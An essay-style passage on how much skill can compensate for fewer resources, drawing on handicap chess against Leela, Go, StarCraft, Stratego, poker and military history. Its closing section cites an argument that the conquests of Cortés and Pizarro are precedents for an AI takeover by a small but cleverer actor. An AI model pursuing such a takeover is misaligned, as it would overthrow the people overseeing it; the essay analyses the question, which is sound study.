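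Suppose an engine can set a trap that wins 90% of the time if the opponent falls for it but only 10% of the time if the opponent finds the right reply. A quiet alternative wins 30% of the time. An engine that assumes the opponent will find the right reply values the trap at 10% and plays the quiet move. But if the opponent has a 40% chance of falling for the trap, setting it wins 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42% of the time. The trap is better whenever the chance of a mistake is above 25%.

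The developers first tried to get this behaviour with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a contempt value of 450 for the knight-odds bot in early 2024, roughly the rating gap the engine was set to assume. Contempt worked less well at larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network had learned from games with full sets of pieces and sometimes evaluated positions as if missing bishops were still on the board.

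The second step was to train networks on handicap games. In the forum thread on the million games, developer Kolby McGowan explains that a Leela network plays without a piece against a network that imitates human play, and the two never swap colours. The new network therefore learns to predict strong moves from one side and human moves from the other. Kaufman says this has taken 100,000 to 500,000 games per network. Training starts from an existing strong network, which avoids the millions of games needed to train one from scratch.

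The third step was to change the search. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes the problem and the solution. Leela explores one continuation at a time, choosing moves for both sides from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result changes how often the search tries each move that led there. This improves the imagined opponent's replies as well as Leela's own moves. After enough searching, the imagined opponent finds the answer to nearly every trap, so Leela stops setting them.

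Joshi's method limits how much the imagined opponent can learn. Once the search has examined a set number of continuations after an opponent's turn, it fixes how often it tries each reply at that turn. If the search has tried the right reply 60% of the time by then, it keeps that rate even if it later finds that the other replies lose. Leela's own moves keep improving. In the earlier example, the trap keeps its value of 42% however long the search continues.

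Joshi tested Leela's ordinary search and a new one at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With the ordinary search, Leela won 23% of the time when it examined 100 positions per move, 35% at 800 and only 25% at 20,000. With the new search, it won 37%, 58% and 82% at the same settings. The new search also raised the bots' ratings against people online by about 150 points.

Examining 25 times as many positions lowered the ordinary search's score at queen odds, but the same increase in computing raised the new search's score by 24 percentage points. If we had tested only the ordinary search, we would have concluded that queen odds were resource-limited. A test of whether cleverness helps may therefore give the wrong answer if the player uses its extra thinking on the wrong question. titotal also gave Stockfish more time at queen odds and still won easily.

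The new method can lead Leela to blunder because it imagines an opponent that never learns, so the developers now divide the search between the two methods. McGowan says that a long enough search still refutes its own tricks.

These changes lead Leela to play moves that look bad by ordinary standards. Sadler found that keeping the position tense mattered much more to Leela's results than playing the objectively best moves. Leela often sacrificed a pawn or two on top of the missing knight and used its remaining pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces. The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to avoid an exchange and choosing pawn structures unfamiliar to most people. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often aimed for a closed position in which the human could make progress only by giving back some material.

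Taking the opponent's weaknesses into account can mean taking fewer risks. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for a version of chess in which players see only part of the board. In one position, the best move against a perfect opponent is a gamble that wins immediately at least half of the time and otherwise loses three points of material. Against a much weaker opponent, a safer endgame would probably be better, even with slightly less material. Obscuro takes the gamble against both because it doesn't model its opponent.

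### Why exchanging pieces helps the side with more

Leela's human opponents usually want to exchange pieces, while Leela usually avoids exchanges. In the discussion of Nakamura's rook-odds match, a forum member suggested that avoiding exchanges works only because people are bad at tactics. Kaufman disagrees, saying he would rather be behind 9 points to 8 than 5 to 4 against any opponent, because equal exchanges increase the leader's proportional advantage, as they did in titotal's games with an extra queen.

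Exchanges also leave fewer moves to check. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared engines playing at a rating of 1500 with people of about the same rating. The engines turned advantages into wins more reliably, because people miscalculated and ran short of time. Both did so more reliably when the advantage arose later in the game, as we would expect if simpler positions are easier to win.

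Navara's five rules for the 2024 match were to keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid creating weaknesses, and watch the clock. These rules are simple and were enough for him to win, but they are hard to follow. In the one early game where he couldn't simplify the position, he ran short of time and lost, although his material advantage had been secure for most of the game.

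The player with the extra knight shouldn't exchange everything, because a king and a single knight can't force checkmate. That player needs to keep some pawns and eventually turn one into a queen. In another game, Navara reached an ending with a knight and pawns against pawns alone, but Leela drew by stalemate. Leela also exchanges pieces when this removes an opponent's most active piece and leaves the others inactive.

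Getting a draw takes less skill than winning. Leela is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so it often accepts a draw by repetition if the opening has gone badly. One forum member with a Lichess rating of 2082 played 14 rook-odds games at 3+2. In most of them, he closed the position and then shuffled his king back and forth. One game lasted 125 moves. He still lost nine games and drew only five.

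### Why time on the clock matters so much

Leela finds most of its moves in a second or two, whatever the time limit, so a slower game helps the human but barely helps Leela. The Leela Chess Zero project infers that for anyone strong enough to win at knight odds in a long game, there is a time limit at which the match would be even. In early 2024 Leela performed at a rating of about 2630 in rapid games (5+5 or slower) and 2700 in blitz. At 1+1 it won 178 games, drew 2 and lost none.

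A few seconds can matter because beating Leela takes so many moves. In the queen-for-knight challenge, human wins took more than 70 moves on average. Over 70 moves, a player has 2.6 seconds per move at 3+0 and 3.6 at 3+1, nearly 40% more. At 90+30, a player has 107 seconds per move, enough to check each of Leela's threats before moving.

The rook-odds bot's performance fell by almost 600 points between the blitz games against top grandmasters and the slow games in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project notes that people are usually estimated to play about 500 points better at the slower speed, and concludes that a handicap makes time even more valuable. That would make sense, because a player who is already winning mainly needs to avoid mistakes. But with only 31 slow games, the 100-point difference between the two figures could easily be chance.

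### Why a handicap is worth more to stronger players

A knight is worth more rating points to stronger players. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of about 50 points among average eight-year-olds and about 1,000 for someone near international master level. Kaufman is rated about 2400 and has given many students knight odds in untimed but fairly quick games. He breaks even with students rated about 1800, so the knight is worth about 600 points at that level. He thinks an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900, which would make it worth 400, 300 and 200 points respectively.

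When weak players meet, an extra knight at the start makes little difference to who wins, because both sides accidentally lose several pieces during the game. Masters seldom give a piece away, so the extra knight usually remains an advantage until the end. In Tullock's formula, more careful play raises r, the exponent that determines how reliably the side with the larger effective effort wins.

The bots' results fit this pattern. Leela Chess Zero's rule of thumb is that each point of material changes a bot's performance by about 70 rating points. Later estimates for slow games put performance at 2600 when the bot gives up one knight and 2000 when it gives up two, a drop of 200 rating points per point of material. Some of the difference may come from changes to the bots, but people also make fewer mistakes in slow games, so they should benefit more from each extra piece.

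titotal's results look like an exception, since an extra queen shouldn't be worth 2,800 points to a player rated 1100. They make more sense if Stockfish lost much of its practical strength along with its queen. The size of a handicap's effect depends on how well the stronger player can use what it has left, as well as on how well the weaker player can protect a lead.

### How reliable the results are

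Most of the million games were played casually online against people who chose to play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* analyses games at 14 handicaps, from two knights to a queen and both rooks, and concludes that the results overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing often carry on. Many players copy Leela's speed and play worse than usual. Some probably resign early, because the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch. The author guesses that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. One user who played over a thousand games also distorts one of the graphs.

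The prize events avoid some of these problems, but they are small. The rook-odds performance rating in Jerusalem is based on 31 games, so chance alone makes it uncertain within a range of about 2220 to 2460. Twelve of the 17 players who received rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings often lag behind their real strength, so allowing for this would raise Leela's performance rating. There is even less evidence for slow knight-odds games, so the estimate of 2600 depends heavily on the judgement of people who build and run the bots.

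Leela also played well below its potential. In Jerusalem it ran up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card and moved at blitz speed, while its opponents had 90 minutes. In Joshi's test, 25 times more search raised the bot's score from 58% to 82%, a gain of about 200 rating points against that opponent. If more search helps similarly in slow games against people, Leela would do considerably better using its full time than it did in Jerusalem. The bots model people in general, so a version trained on one person's past games might find more of that person's blind spots.

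So the online results probably overstate Leela's strength, while the slow events may understate it. Even so, skill can overcome a much larger deficit than titotal's games suggested. Most grandmasters still lost to Leela at blitz, even though they had extra material, knew what the bot was trying to do and often played dozens of games against it.

A large enough handicap can overcome any advantage in skill. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess played Leela without its bishops and knights, which left it with 27 points of material against 39. The commenter drew one game by accidental stalemate and won within about ten attempts, by keeping pieces defended and exchanging whenever possible. Once Leela had only a rook left, it had so few moves that a near-beginner could check them all.

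## Other games: time, luck, hidden information and ceilings on skill

Unlike chess, most contests involve luck, hidden information or opponents who can act at any time, and each of these features changes how far skill can make up for fewer resources. Other games let us study these features separately. None of them has a record comparable to Leela's million handicap games, so the numbers are mostly rougher than those for chess.

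### Handicap stones in Go

Go is the closest comparison, because it also has no luck or hidden information. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Nordic Go Dojo's *Table* values a stone at about 13 points. The first handicap stone is worth half that, because it amounts to moving first without giving the opponent the usual compensation points. Two stones are therefore worth 19.5 points and four stones 45.5.

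In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, took a two-stone head start against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He lost the first game and won the next two, as 권 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). Shin had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

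Shin protected his lead much as titotal had protected an extra queen. In the second game he chose a long standard sequence that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo still reduced his lead to 4½ points. KataGo needed to gain only about 0.13 points per move, over about 145 moves, to cancel the handicap.

A two-stone handicap should decide a game of Go between perfect players. Shin started the third game against KataGo with two stones, which gave him an 18½-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He had lost the first game with the same handicap. The 99% estimate is presumably based on both sides playing like a program.

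Three games are too few to establish a break-even handicap. A player who would win only 30% of such games in the long run still has a 22% chance of winning at least two out of three. But other results point to a similar range. The forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* mentions that the professional Choi Cheolhan once beat KataGo with two stones, while another professional, Yoonyoung, lost a whole series played mostly with three.

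Professionals need more stones in fast games. In several games in April 2026, each player had five minutes, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. According to *Code Name* (xela, 2026), the human lost on time at three stones, won at four, won one of three games at five, and won both games at six. The break-even number is perhaps two stones for the world's best player in a slow game, and four or five for a professional in a fast one. That would more than double the handicap in points, but the slow and fast games involved different players and possibly different programs.

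These numbers could rise, as they did in chess. KataGo still makes mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports a success rate of 90.8% for it in matches against a program that solves positions exactly. KataGo also adjusts little for what people find difficult, and adjusting for this was the main improvement in the Leela bots.

### What extra computing buys, and where it stops

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and played them against each other. Between random and perfect play, training with ten times as much computing raised a program's rating by about 500 Elo points.

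By the Elo formula, this means the odds of winning are the ratio of the two sides' computing raised to the power 500/400, or 1.25. This is Tullock's contest success function with computing in place of resources and r = 1.25. A program with twice its opponent's computing should win about 70% of the time, which Jones rounds to two thirds, and one with ten times as much should win 95%. Jones notes that a very simple game behaves in nearly the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time.

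More computing stops helping once a program plays perfectly. On a 9×9 board, Jones's program reached perfect play in a little under three hours on one graphics card, and a supercomputer could have done no better against a perfect opponent. But each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, a 13×13 board would take the same card about 300 days. Each step also added 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play, so players can differ more in skill on a larger board.

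Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that ratings also rose with the logarithm of the amount of computing in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. But in later experiments with draughts and the African game Oware, Neumann and Gros (2024) report in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that neural networks beyond a certain size played worse. The networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware programs trained with different settings got higher ratings. Games of Oware and draughts often end in the same few positions, with an almost empty board. The larger networks learned these easy endings better but forgot what they had learned about openings, which matter far more.

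As in noughts and crosses, the ceiling on skill in chess protects a weaker player only if that player is close to it. People play too far below perfect chess for the ceiling to help them against engines.

Draws can also limit the stronger side's score. If a fraction d of games are drawn, even a player who wins all the others scores only 1 − d/2 of the points. In the 100-game final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) Season 29 in 2026, Stockfish beat the newcomer Reckless 59–41. It won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

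Stockfish had also won the Season 11 final in 2018 by 59–41, but with 20 wins, 78 draws and 2 losses. With that many draws, it could have scored at most 61, so the draws hid much of its superiority. Draws explain less of the 2026 result, because that final had 36, the fewest in any final Stockfish has won, and Stockfish could have scored up to 82.

Draws are fewer partly because the organisers choose openings that favour one side. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists White as the winner of the first two games of the 2026 final, so neither engine gained a lead from them. An opening that is too balanced produces two draws, and one that is too unbalanced produces one win for each engine. Better play changes the result only when the opening advantage is close to the boundary between a win and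 a draw.

The losing finalist has scored at least 40 points in every season since the start of 2018, including those listed in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Jouni, 2026). Chess engines could still be improving despite these scores, because only engines close in strength reach the final.

### When the game doesn't wait

In a turn-based game, a slow thinker runs short of time only if there is a clock. In a real-time game, the opponent keeps moving while the player thinks, which helps the side that decides and acts faster, even if its decisions are worse.

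GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI language model, has played StarCraft II through a text interface, taking about six seconds to produce each set of orders. Against the fifth difficulty level of the built-in computer opponent, it won about half of its games when the game paused for each set of orders, but none when the game kept running.

An experimenter then matched the model against the easiest level and delayed its answers, playing ten games at each setting. The model won all ten with no added delay, all ten with 6 extra seconds, nine with 12, seven with 18, two with 25 and none with 31. The model and the quality of its decisions were the same throughout. In one game that it lost, it had over 12,000 minerals to spend but its army consisted of workers, because it couldn't turn the minerals into soldiers before the next attack.

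The experiment used one old model and few games, so the exact delays matter less than how sharply the results changed. The model still won nearly every game when it was three times slower, but lost nearly every game when it was five times slower. A better planner might have coped with longer delays by queueing orders for several possible attacks, but the experiment didn't test that.

For stronger programs, the worry was the opposite, that they won by acting faster than people can. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals 10–0 in matches made public in January 2019, sometimes with bursts of commands faster and more precise than any person could produce. DeepMind limited a later version to 22 actions in any five seconds and restricted its view to what fits on a player's screen. In *Nature* that October, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported that this version ranked above 99.8%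 of active players. Some professionals could still beat it. Speed may therefore have accounted for part of AlphaStar's advantage over the very best players, since nobody had shown that it could beat them consistently without it.

Generals.io, a simpler game, separates speed from judgement better. Each player expands an army across a grid and tries to capture the opponent's base, making at most one move every half second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that ran on a laptop and competed in the game's public rankings for two months. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's players regard as the best ever, by 189 games to 67.

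Some of the program's advantage may still come from speed. The rules limited how many moves it could make, but it never hesitated, and someone who stops to think for two seconds may give up four moves.

Preparation can replace thinking during the game. Jones found that for every tenfold increase in computing during training, a Hex program needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to perform equally well, until it needed almost none. A player that has practised enough can respond at once, so a real-time contest favours the side that did more of its thinking beforehand.

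In some strategy games, people can outwit computer opponents that have more resources. At its highest levels, StarCraft II's built-in opponent sees the whole map and gathers resources faster than a person can, yet good players beat it. In Civilization VI, a turn-based game about building an empire, computer players at the hardest setting start with three settlers while the human starts with one, but experienced players still win regularly. These opponents follow fairly predictable rules, so people can find a weakness and use it in every game.

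No one seems to have published a test of how large a head start a weaker StarCraft player would need to break even with a stronger one. Extrapolating from chess would be hard, because StarCraft players use resources to produce more resources. Resources also produce more resources in Generals.io, where a player can use 40 to 50 units to capture a castle that then produces a unit every other turn. The castle replaces those units in 80 to 100 turns, or less than a minute. Before players have much land, one castle doubles their production.

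Growth of this kind magnifies any early lead. It helps a cleverer side that starts level, because small gains from good decisions keep growing. A cleverer side that starts behind has to catch up quickly or prevent its opponent from expanding. A one-minute head start might help a player more than a much larger gift of units late in the game.

### Hidden information

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker, where programs had already beaten top professionals. The program DeepNash reached the level of human experts at Stratego in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but the best human players were still better.

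That changed with Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, and a second neural network learned to predict an opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options against them, and shifts towards the moves that turn out best.

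Ataraxos played 20 games against four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Its 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Training it cost a few thousand dollars.

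Strong Stratego players have to vary their play at random so that opponents can't predict it, which sometimes means choosing a plan that happens to fail. Sokota and colleagues say that competent players therefore beat top players more often than in chess. In this respect, hidden information reduces the stronger player's advantage. But it also lets a good reasoner draw conclusions from an opponent's behaviour and disguise its own. A player can stay safe in matching pennies by tossing a coin, but in Stratego even the best human player couldn't find a mix of moves that was safe against Ataraxos.

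The Generals.io program offers a rare chance to measure how much hidden information reasoning can recover. Players see only the squares next to their own territory and the total size of each side's army and land. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 patches and recorded which patch one part of the network focused on. They found that this part seemed to track the enemy general's location.

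Before the two sides met, it focused on the right patch on 3% of turns, hardly better than the 1.6% expected from guessing. After they met but before the general came into view, it was right on 32% of turns and within one patch on 79%. The program had almost nothing to reason from at first, and a smarter one could have done little better. A few sightings of enemy troops then let it narrow down the location, perhaps partly by noticing attacks that didn't come. Straka and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that the program uses this part of the network to choose its moves.

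So hidden information protects the weaker side only while it stays hidden and leaves no traces. The games in these tests gave both sides equal forces and ways to investigate. Nobody seems to have tested Ataraxos with fewer pieces than its opponent, so we don't know how large a deficit it could overcome.

### How long luck can hide an edge

Poker adds the luck of the deal. Suppose a good player's winnings per 100 hands have an average of μ = 5 big blinds and a standard deviation of σ = 90 big blinds, where the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes.

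After N blocks of 100 hands, the player's expected winnings are Nμ. If the blocks are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only σ√N, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The edge stands out from the luck once expected winnings are z standard deviations above zero. Setting Nμ = zσ√N and solving for N gives

N = (zσ/μ)².

With z = 2, N is (2 × 90/5)² = 1,296 blocks, or about 130,000 hands. At 30 hands an hour, that would take more than two years of full-time play. After that many hands, the better player has about a 98% chance of being ahead, compared with 52% after 100 hands and 71% after 10,000. Halving the edge quadruples the number of hands needed to reach the same chance.

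The same formula works for other games if we count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In the table, we use each observed result as an estimate of the true edge and assume that games are independent.

| Contest | Result | Games needed at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stratego, Ataraxos against Niemeijer | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | 3 |
| Generals.io, program against Mithraaaa | 189 wins, 67 losses | 14 |
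| Generals.io, program against shimatetsu, another top player | 32 wins, 18 losses | 47 |
| Chess, Stockfish against Reckless | 41 wins, 36 draws, 23 losses | 75 |
| Dice game that the better player wins 55% of the time | assumed | about 400 |
| Poker, 5 big blinds per 100 hands | assumed | about 130,000 hands |

The figures for Stratego and chess are especially rough, because three games are too few for the approximation and TCEC's paired openings cancel some of the luck. Even so, it took far fewer games to show who was better in Stratego than in chess, although Stratego hides far more from the players. The size of the gap in skill mattered more than the type of game.

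Luck helps the weaker side mainly in short contests, so the cleverer side has to be able to afford a long one. If a poker player starts with B big blinds, never adds money and always plays for the same stakes, the chance of eventually going broke is roughly

e^(−2μB/σ²),

with μ and σ measured per 100 hands as before. With 1,000 big blinds, our good player goes broke 29% of the time. With 2,000 the risk is about 8%, and with 4,000 it is below 1%.

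Skill and reserves enter this formula only as the product μB, so a player with half the edge needs twice the money to be equally safe. Doubling the size of the swings due to luck quadruples the money every player needs. Poker players can also reduce the risk by moving to lower stakes after a bad run, an option rarely open to a general who has lost most of an army in one battle.

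## What wars and conquests show about numbers and skill

Wars are harder to learn from than games, because states choose when to fight and historical records rarely separate a commander's judgement from the army's weapons, training and allies. Researchers have nevertheless compared hundreds of battles and wars to see whether numbers, wealth or skill best explains the results. They reach conflicting answers, partly because they measure different things.

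### Do battles follow Lanchester's laws?

In February 1945, American forces landed on Iwo Jima, a Pacific island where about 21,500 Japanese soldiers were dug into caves and concrete bunkers. In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, Engel (1954) used the square law to reconstruct how many Americans were in action each day. In the reconstruction that matched the records, each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day, and each American put 0.0106 Japanese out of action.

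A defender was therefore about five times as effective as an attacker, presumably in large part because of the fortifications. Under the square law, that advantage offsets being outnumbered by at most √5.1, or about 2.3, to one, so the 21,500 defenders could match roughly 48,700 attackers. The Americans started with 54,000 and added 19,000 within a week.

*Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated Engel's test with modern computers. It scored each formula by R², which is 1 when the calculated numbers match the recorded ones perfectly. The square law scored 0.994, the linear law 0.903, and a third formula, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size, 0.941. *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* (Samz, 1972) had already found that the square law also fitted a revised set of figures.

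This is weaker support than it sounds. No daily record of Japanese losses exists, so the Japanese side of the battle is calculated from the equations themselves. American strength mostly declined smoothly, and many curves can fit a smooth decline. Stymfal found a wide range of other formulas that scored above 0.99. When he calculated Japanese effectiveness separately for each day, it varied a lot and tended to fall, whereas Lanchester treated it as constant.

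Researchers have better data for two other battles of the Second World War, Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944–45. Lucas and Turkes (2004) used daily records of both in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*. According to Stymfal's review, they found that none of the basic laws fitted well and none consistently beat the others. When Lucas and John Dinges then counted only the troops who were fighting at Kursk each day, the linear law fitted best, with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.29 for the square law.

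Jerome Bracken favoured the linear law for the Ardennes campaign. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) then added air sorties and data from the whole campaign, and neither the linear nor the square law fitted. In Fricker's best formula, a side's losses didn't depend on the size of the enemy. *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) examined the 1950 Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea, where the square law also failed, even when each side's effectiveness was allowed to change between three phases of the campaign.

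The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) says that theorists have put far more work into extending the equations than into testing them. The institute compiled the data for many of the existing tests. Its *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests in a row that failed to establish the square law and did hardly better for the linear law.

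So we have little reason to think that a real army outnumbered three to one must be nine times as effective as its enemy to match it. A large battle is many smaller fights, and at any given moment most of the bigger army may be waiting, moving or guarding something. The smaller side benefits from keeping those troops out of the fighting, as in MacKay's example of fighting an army in parts.

### Numbers, wealth and the use of force

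In two collections of historical battles that the Dupuy Institute discusses, the ratio of forces was a poor predictor of who won. Yet Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, analysed battles from 1600 to 1973, covering leadership, morale and surprise as well as numbers, and concluded that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout. These findings can both be right. A general with fewer troops tends to accept battle only with some other advantage, such as surprise, so a simple comparison of numbers hides how much they mattered.

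The political scientist Stephen Biddle writes in *Military Power* (2006) that the standard measures of military capability predict results no better than coin flips. He thinks the missing factor is how armies use what they have. American experts' closest forecast of their own side's casualties in the 1991 Gulf War was more than twice the true figure. Most forecasts were over ten times too high, and some official ones were over 200 times too high.

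Biddle argues that by 1914 firepower had become so deadly that troops who moved in the open in large groups were likely to die. Armies survived by learning what he calls the modern system. Small units spread out, use cover and move independently while others fire to make the enemy take cover, and commanders hold reserves well behind the front. An army that can do this is much less exposed to better weapons. In Lanchester's terms, it denies the enemy the visible targets that the square law depends on.

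On Biddle's account, numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant. A large army that can't use the modern system loses its soldiers before their numbers can matter. Biddle finds that when both sides master the system, new technology has changed the results surprisingly little since 1918. The system is also hard to carry out, and many armies have never managed it.

In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, Michael Beckley (2010) replied that skill of this kind comes mainly from wealth. He used data on 381 battles fought since 1900, of which 223 had enough information for his main analysis. He measured effectiveness by dividing the attacker's casualties by the defender's, and found that the side with the higher income per person consistently did better. If he used natural logarithms, an attacker with three times the defender's income per person would suffer about 38% fewer casualties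 for each one it inflicted than an attacker with the same income as the defender, other things being equal.

Earlier researchers had found that armies from better-educated countries fought better, but in Beckley's analysis, years of schooling no longer mattered once he controlled for income. Military spending per soldier also stopped mattering once he controlled for all his other factors. He concludes that a state can't simply buy an effective army. The army needs engineers, spare parts, experienced managers and enough money to let soldiers practise. Soviet tank engines reportedly wore out within 500 hours, so the army kept much of its equipment in storage and used it only once or twice a year.

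Beckley's figures don't fully support his claim that development is the primary cause of military effectiveness. Adding income to his model raised the share of variation it explained from 42% to only 46%. When he measured development by energy use or by iron and steel production instead, the effect disappeared once he also allowed for culture.

Income per person also doesn't separate the effects of resources and skill, because richer countries can both buy better tanks and train their officers to make better decisions. Beckley and Biddle therefore disagree more about where skill comes from than about whether it matters. If Beckley is right, a poor army can't easily make up for poverty with skill, because acquiring skill takes money.

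His study also measures casualties, but an army can inflict more casualties than it suffers and still lose the war. Beckley quotes a Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but the eleventh Russian is a problem. Under the square law, the fourth Russian would already be a problem, because being ten times as effective makes up for being outnumbered by only 3.2 to one.

### How often the weak win

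Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined who wins whole wars between very unequal opponents. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the ratio was still at least five to one. His later book of the same title covers 200 such wars since 1800. The weak side won 28.5% of them, and its share of wins rose from 11.8% in 1800–1849 to 51.2% in 1950–1999.

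Arreguín-Toft explains these outcomes by strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from taking territory. An indirect one aims to break the enemy's will to fight. Weak sides do this through guerrilla warfare, and strong sides through what he calls barbarism, mainly attacks on civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the strong side won 76% of the wars. When they used opposite approaches, the weak side won 63%, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. He argues that delay helps the weak side because the strong side expected a quick victory. As the war continues, the strong side's leaders must commit more force or look incompetent, and either way pressure grows at home to end the war.

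In the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese regular units usually lost pitched battles against American troops. Their leaders studied these defeats and shifted more effort to guerrilla warfare. In the battles they did fight, they tried to get so close to the Americans that artillery and aircraft couldn't fire without hitting both sides.

Guerrilla warfare is a fairly simple strategy for denying a stronger enemy victory, but it needs somewhere to hide, a population willing to help, and an enemy with some restraint. A richer side can sometimes remove the hiding places. In the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859, fighters ambushed Russian columns from the forests of Chechnya and vanished. The Russians cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds.

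Strategy explains much less of the rise in weak-side victories than Arreguín-Toft suggests. Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of the total in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2% in the second half of the twentieth. If the weak side wins 63% of those wars and 24% of the rest, this change should have raised its overall share of victories from about 26% to 33%, but the share rose by almost 40 percentage points. Something else must have changed, perhaps nationalism, foreign support for rebels or how much rich countries were willing to sacrifice for distant territory.

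The figures for strategy also have a weakness, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. That makes sense if the strong side was trying to conquer something. But guerrillas can often prolong a war they cannot win, so this choice makes their strategy look more successful.

### Why the studies disagree

Beckley cites several studies in which the materially weaker side won about half of all modern wars, while in Arreguín-Toft's data it won 28.5%. The figures differ partly because "weaker" in the first can mean only slightly weaker. Even Arreguín-Toft's threshold is lower than it sounds. Because he multiplies population by armed forces, a country with 3.2 times its opponent's people and 3.2 times its troops counts as ten times as strong. He then halves the stronger side's score, which leaves it five times as strong, just enough to meet the threshold.

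These measures also count resources that a state has but doesn't use in the war. Arreguín-Toft rates the United States about 50 times as powerful as North Vietnam by counting all American forces and the whole American population. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article on forecasting wars between great powers, similarly criticizes GDP comparisons because they assume that a country will devote its whole economy to the war, and they leave out how ready its forces are and whether it can get them to the battlefield.

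The biggest problem is that wars are not a random sample of disputes. Suppose a large country has disputes with 100 small ones. In 90 of them the small country would certainly lose, so it gives way without fighting. In the other ten the small country has mountains or a powerful ally, so it fights, with an even chance of winning. The record would show small countries winning half of their wars, but if all 100 disputes had led to war, they would have won only five.

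Beckley argues that material strength seems to predict the outcomes of wars so badly because of how wars start. They tend to start when the sides are closely matched in some mixture of strength and determination, because otherwise one of them would back down. Weak states therefore do better in the records than they would if they had to fight every stronger state that made demands on them. Guerrillas similarly avoid battles they expect to lose.

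Governments don't always choose their wars well, though. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won over 70% of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945. If states start wars expecting to win, many recent leaders have misjudged their chances badly. Some of the weak side's victories may therefore reflect the strong side's mistaken decision to fight.

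### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec empire had fallen. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, with 168 men, while Atahualpa's army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests as precedents for what AI might do. He argues that a small, divided group that knew little about the region could conquer it because its technology and its strategic and diplomatic cunning were better than its opponents', though not enormously better.

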